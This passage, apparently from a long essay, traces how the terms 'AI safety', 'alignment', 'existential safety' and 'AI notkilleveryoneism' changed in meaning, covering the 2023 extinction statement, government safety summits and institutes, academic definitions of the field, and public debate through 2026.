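By this time many people in the community had switched to "alignment". According to a history in the comments on *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, the term goes back to Stuart Russell's phrase "the value alignment problem" in November 2014. Yudkowsky adopted "AI alignment" in 2015, and it became popular in 2018, when a newsletter and then the Alignment Forum used it in their names. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, which he quotes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger called the term more popular than "AI safety" and more specific to existential safety.

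The word "alignment" was ambiguous almost from the start. Yudkowsky defined it as the whole problem of developing advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The researcher Paul Christiano used it for getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. Christiano later called the broad definition "extremely bad", because almost everyone in AI thinks their work leads to good outcomes and so would count as doing alignment.

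In a short note in early 2023, Krueger asked people to keep "alignment" for the technical problem and to use "existential safety" for the cause. His main reason was that solving the technical problem might not be enough. Users could still cause a disaster with machines that obey them perfectly: "if everyone woke up 1000000x smarter tomorrow, the world might end by noon." Governments could also lower the risk by means unrelated to alignment, and a modest improvement in alignment might mainly increase demand for AI.

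Critch had made a related argument in 2020 by comparing AI to pollution, which nobody wants but many people cause by driving to work. Christiano replied under Critch's November post that alignment reduces risk directly, because developers who can control what their AI is trying to do are less likely to release systems that do what nobody wants. Firms and governments could use the same techniques. This is a good argument for working on alignment, but using one word for both implies that alignment is the whole of existential safety, which the argument does not show.

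Commercial success then changed the meaning of "alignment", as it had changed the meaning of "safety". GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, could do many tasks but did not reliably follow instructions, and developers used alignment techniques to turn it into a product. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes how researchers began to use the word for getting language models to do what people want. *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* objects that training GPT to understand and follow instructions is work on capability and that OpenAI was wrong to call it alignment. Christiano's definition makes this objection less convincing, since a model that tries to follow its user's instructions is aligned in his sense.

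Some members gave up on the word "alignment". *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes "aimability" for getting a machine to do what its owner intends and "goalcraft" for choosing good goals. Its author had run Twitter polls in which respondents split fairly evenly over whether "alignment" meant the first or the second.

### "Security" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

One member of the community discovered that internet companies already had "trust and safety" departments, which dealt with things like pornography and racism. Another suggested "security" instead, as a more prestigious word attached to a more relevant body of research. The best reply compared AI to a boat. Boat security stops thieves from taking the boat, boat safety stops passengers from falling off, and preventing an AI catastrophe seemed more like safety. The response was that advanced AI is itself an adversary: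 "the issue is that the boat is thinking!" This fairly describes what the community fears and why ordinary safety engineering may not be enough. But "security" also suggests an outside attacker, so it would have caused a new confusion.

Yudkowsky's solution was "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name that no company would want to use for its content filter. It was in use on MIRI's website by 21 March 2023, in a post that casually glossed it in brackets as "alignment", which suggests that readers already knew the joke. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Yudkowsky replied in Time that six months was not nearly enough. He kept the word "safety" there but specified that he meant "not killing literally everyone". On 10 May *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023) welcomed that, since the letter and the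 reply, it was "suddenly okay" to talk about the danger openly.

The name is blunt, but using it implies a prediction. One critic asked people to avoid it unless they were confident that misaligned AI would kill literally everyone, and many who worked on existential risk lacked that confidence. The name also failed to spread. Another critic complained that Yudkowsky had campaigned against "AI safety" and "AI alignment" without offering a replacement people would use, leaving the movement with no name its own members endorsed.

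### The case for keeping "AI safety"

Defenders of "AI safety" could point out that people understood the name. An economist who taught the subject to undergraduates at Smith College, when asked about "alignment", said that "AI safety" was far clearer to newcomers. *Branding* makes the same case for "AGI safety", arguing that engineers, politicians and military leaders nod when they hear "safety" but that "alignment" means nothing to them. "Safety" also covers work that is not strictly alignment, such as confining a system or limiting it to narrow tasks.

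The word also helped with recruitment. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which set out research problems for academics in machine learning. Two of the colleagues, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on "Concrete Problems". Hendrycks later told the EA Forum that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk", and presented many of the same problems again with existential risk included. The broad name let academics contribute useful work without accepting the argument about existential risk, but those who read only the first version did not see that argument, an example of the lack of candour that worried the name's critics.

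Critch accepted that "AI safety" might help to build coalitions, and objected only to treating it as a synonym for existential safety. He and Krueger also thought it "a feature, not a bug" that many principles of existential safety have present-day counterparts. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, whether it concerns privacy or superintelligence. But someone who judged efforts this way and thought extinction far worse than anything else AI might do would still favour the work that the narrow sense was meant to describe.

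The most persuasive defence of the name is that a replacement would also have been watered down. One commenter on Krueger's note told people who wanted a mainstream word for catastrophic risk to "expect it to be watered down for some time". Another replied that this could happen even to "existential risk", though that term was a safer bet. The history of "alignment" supports the prediction, as does a remark Krueger heard from a researcher who said they worked on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

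## The extinction statement and the dispute over the word since 2023

Critch complained in 2020 that people who feared extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives dropped the euphemism and signed a one-sentence statement. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not contain the word "safety", although a nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety published it.

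### How the statement was made

The idea came from David Krueger, who had been promoting the term "existential safety". Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared that talking about it would hurt their careers. Similarly, the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the Center wanted to make it widely known how many experts shared that concern.

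The Center first showed the statement to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The statement then reached the big AI companies, where some employees also signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was short so that people who disagreed about the exact risks or about remedies could sign it. He said that a list of 30 proposed interventions "dilutes the message".

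The Future of Life Institute's letter in March had shown that a specific demand could lose support. It asked for a six-month pause and gathered more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had criticised it for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement hardly had more nuance, but at least dropped the call for a pause. Altman signed the statement, but because it made no specific demand, nobody could tell from a signature what the signer wanted done.

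More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of publication. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

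Some signers had once been more guarded, including Hendrycks and two contributors to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and John Schulman. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such worries only in private. This supports part of Critch's complaint, since some people had evidently been saying less in public than they believed, but it doesn't show that they had chosen the word "safety" for that purpose.

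### Present harms

Critics replied within a day. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. They wrote that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue machine might do, and much earlier. They also distrusted the executives who had signed, because those executives were best placed to gather power through AI and the regulation they were asking for would entrench them further.

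Lazar and his co-writers then argued that if the signers thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If the signers thought the danger still depended on a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate, the harms AI was already doing should come first. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Lajoie and Sridhar also objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence. Both belong to Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works.

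Supporters of the statement denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. Hendrycks said societies could manage several risks at once, and he listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate ones. The Center for AI Safety's press release called it crucial to address the harms people were already suffering. Hendrycks also pointed out that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and he thought it was not too early to set up institutions for AI.

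The point about pandemics is a fair answer to the dilemma, because a danger can be years away and still need years of preparation. The reply is a weaker answer to the worry about power. More than 100 of the signers were professors of AI, who had little to gain from rules that protect large companies, so corporate self-interest doesn't explain the statement as a whole well. But the executives could still benefit from a warning that the professors sincerely believed. Both sides argued from plausibility, without measurements, about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms.

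### Two governments in November 2023

Before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several organisations asked ministers to interpret "safety" broadly. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted it to cover discriminatory hiring software and poor working conditions for people who help produce AI. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* asked for safeguards against both AI's immediate effects on lives and livelihoods and its longer-term existential risk.

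Britain mostly narrowed the subject by type of system. Its summit and its new AI Safety Institute concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, but covered a wide range of harms. As Fearnley and Habli describe it, the summit's discussion paper grouped these into societal harms (including bias and disruption to the labour market), misuse and loss of control. Britain's main concern would therefore have included a frontier model that rejected women for jobs, but not an old hiring program that did the same.

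The United States put more weight on harms people were already suffering. Vice-President Kamala Harris, in Britain for the summit, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) reads the question as challenging the summit's framing by asking "safety for whom?" Harris also used "existential" more broadly than Critch and Krueger, who had chosen the word because the meaning of "safety" was too easy to stretch.

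American policy was as broad as the speech. President Biden's executive order on AI ranged from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity, and the new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. The declaration that countries signed at the summit was broad too. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that it had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

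Wang regards this looseness as useful. He calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning that different groups can work together on a roughly shared understanding of it without agreeing on a definition. His example is the executive order, which several such groups had shaped. The looseness is less useful when a law has to say which models are safe. Wang compares two texts, and a model could satisfy either one and fail the other: the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at preventing mass casualties and very large financial losses.

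### Nelson and Yudkowsky

In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, covers the argument and includes the views of several people with a stake in it.

Yudkowsky, who by then had his own blunter name, "AI notkilleveryoneism", wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks' AI systems grant loans fairly. He said it is usually wiser "to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute similarly advised that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

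Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint, replied that nobody was broadening the term. In her account, academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems required, technology companies' trust and safety teams built on that, and this work "always included a broad definition of safety". She said Britain had tried to narrow the term to technical issues with future advanced systems.

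Nelson's claim is half right historically. People had studied harmful algorithms for years, and John Fox was working on the safety of medical AI long before the extinction debate. But people were already using the phrase "AI safety" about superintelligence in 2003, and Albergotti reports that, until recently, those who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields.

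Yudkowsky's explanation for the change is no better supported. He guessed that AI bias researchers, most of whom he thought were scornful of extinction risk, were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". He offered no evidence of such a plan, and according to Krueger, Yudkowsky's own community had begun broadening the term around 2015 to gain respectability. Yudkowsky's practical argument doesn't depend on any of this, because two problems may need different experts and remedies whichever group used the phrase first.

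Albergotti sided with Yudkowsky on the practical point. He asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. One person who attended the panel feared that the public would come to see AI safety as what conservatives call "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and some people now counted decisions about the ethnicity of generated faces as part of AI safety.

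### The case for a broad definition

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini gave the most careful defence of the broad sense. Their paper *What Is AI Safety?* defines the "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The main rival to this view is the "Catastrophic Conception", under which the field is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems.

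Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that people in the field profess the first and practise the second. They borrow a distinction between a manifest concept, the rule people believe they follow when they use a word, and an operative concept, the rule they actually follow. A university's staff, for example, might sincerely believe that they admit students on merit while favouring the children of donors. Their evidence for the manifest concept is the definition of accidents in "Concrete Problems" and the US institute's stated aim of understanding and mitigating the risks of advanced AI. For the operative concept, they cite the Alignment Forum, which was created mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced, and the study by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that practitioners are generally interested in preventing long-term catastrophes.

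This evidence is almost entirely quotations, which show how prominent members describe their work, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini did not count which papers or grant applications the field rejects. They also read Richard Ngo's phrase "AGI safety" as a sign that he accepts the Catastrophic Conception of the whole field, but it suggests the opposite, since he chose it because he thought "AI safety" too broad. Hilton's shifting use of "AI safety" in the exchange about the 300 people illustrates the gap better.

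They argue mainly about which concept of AI safety people ought to use. A good one, they say, should explain what the field's typical research projects have in common, and using it should help reduce the harm that AI does.

On the first test, they argue that most technical safety research has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model writes both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such things. Methods for interpreting a model or making it robust apply to harms of any size. A definition limited to catastrophe would therefore divide the field arbitrarily. They also reject defining AI safety as simply a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude many regulatory proposals, as well as philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

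They imagine research communities organised around each definition for the second test. Under the Safety Conception, funders and governments choose projects and experts by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Under the Catastrophic Conception, work on present harms automatically gets lower priority. Two teams could run similar experiments on a current model, and only the team that described its results as a step towards controlling future systems would count as doing safety research. Companies could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective rules.

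The broad definition still excludes research on whether a company has any legitimate right to make decisions about people, because that is a question about power more than harm. It also excludes work on justice for people whom AI has already injured. Based on this definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and want safety funders to consider research that never mentions existential risk.

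They take most seriously the objection that a broader field would neglect catastrophe and so leave people less safe. They reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, but they suspect it doesn't, which would make the narrow field the more dangerous one.

That reply assumes what the objector doubts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that their imagined broad community chooses projects on merit, but real funders may not. They themselves observe that technical work is much easier to do and assess on existing systems. Funders who like measurable results would then tend to favour work on present harms, even if work on catastrophe deserved more support. Members of the AI safety community had worried about this kind of drift for years. A fair comparison would assume ordinary biases in both the broad and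 the narrow field, and it is much less clear which would then prevent more harm.

### Concept creep

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think one community has narrowed a broad word, but Fearnley and Habli think the word was narrow to begin with and several groups have stretched it. They take the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to expand over time. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. Later the word spread to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and to milder cases, such as one-off or unintended acts.

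Compared with its meaning in safety science, "safety" in AI has expanded both sideways, to new kinds of harm, and downward, to less severe ones. Fearnley and Habli count systemic injustice and existential risk as sideways expansions, and concern for users' emotional wellbeing as a downward one. On this view, researchers who study biased loans and those who fear superintelligence have both adopted a term that engineers were already using.

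Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is good overall. One benefit, they think, is that it could improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry developed the method more than 60 years ago, and most safety cases still deal with physical harm. Once "safety" can refer to many harms, developers have to specify which ones they have considered, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. The drawbacks include factional disputes and the danger that a word covering everything will be useless in practice.

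Fearnley and Habli attribute the creep largely to the technology, since chatbots that hold intimate conversations can do kinds of harm that a car's brakes cannot. This explains the new interest in emotional wellbeing well, but not the existential-risk sense, which was already in use in 2003, when no machine came near to posing such a danger. That sense came from a separate community with its own concerns, and engineers encountered it later.

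In *AI safety for everyone*, a 2025 review of the research literature, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh lament, according to Fearnley and Habli, that existential risk may have drawn attention away from engineers' long-standing work on making AI dependable. Kasirzadeh had signed the extinction statement two years earlier. The two positions are consistent, since a person can want governments to take the risk of extinction seriously and still object when the name of a whole research field comes to mean work on that risk.

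### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Both governments then dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One member of the community had once proposed the term "security", but British ministers had their own reasons for choosing it.

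By then the fear voiced at the White House committee's panel had largely come true. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss widely held concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks this was easier because racial and gender bias had been major targets of early safety work on language models. He isn't sure how well the tactic worked, but he believes it led to some of the rebranding as "AI security". If he is right, the broad sense of "AI safety" had a drawback that its defenders did not consider, which is that people who disliked one part of the agenda could use it to discredit the rest.

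Krueger also reports that the name has "come full circle" and that "AI safety" is again shorthand for existential safety, although it also covers a larger set of concerns, as the contents of the *International AI Safety Report* indicate. Bengio led that report, which 30 countries commissioned at the 2023 summit and which assesses a wide range of risks. Krueger is describing the usage he hears around him, and nobody appears to have tested his claim against a large sample of writing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the same trend, which they dislike.

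In September 2026 the subject reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. It reports that people outside the companies increasingly hear such figures as "a safety alarm". They were applying the everyday meaning of safety, the one they use for planes and medicines, to the risk of human extinction.

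According to Axios, millions of people learned that week that leading AI researchers debate the odds of extinction. Some of them had almost certainly heard of the danger before, since the Center's 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. They were probably more shocked that people building the technology agreed about the danger, although the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement more than three years earlier.
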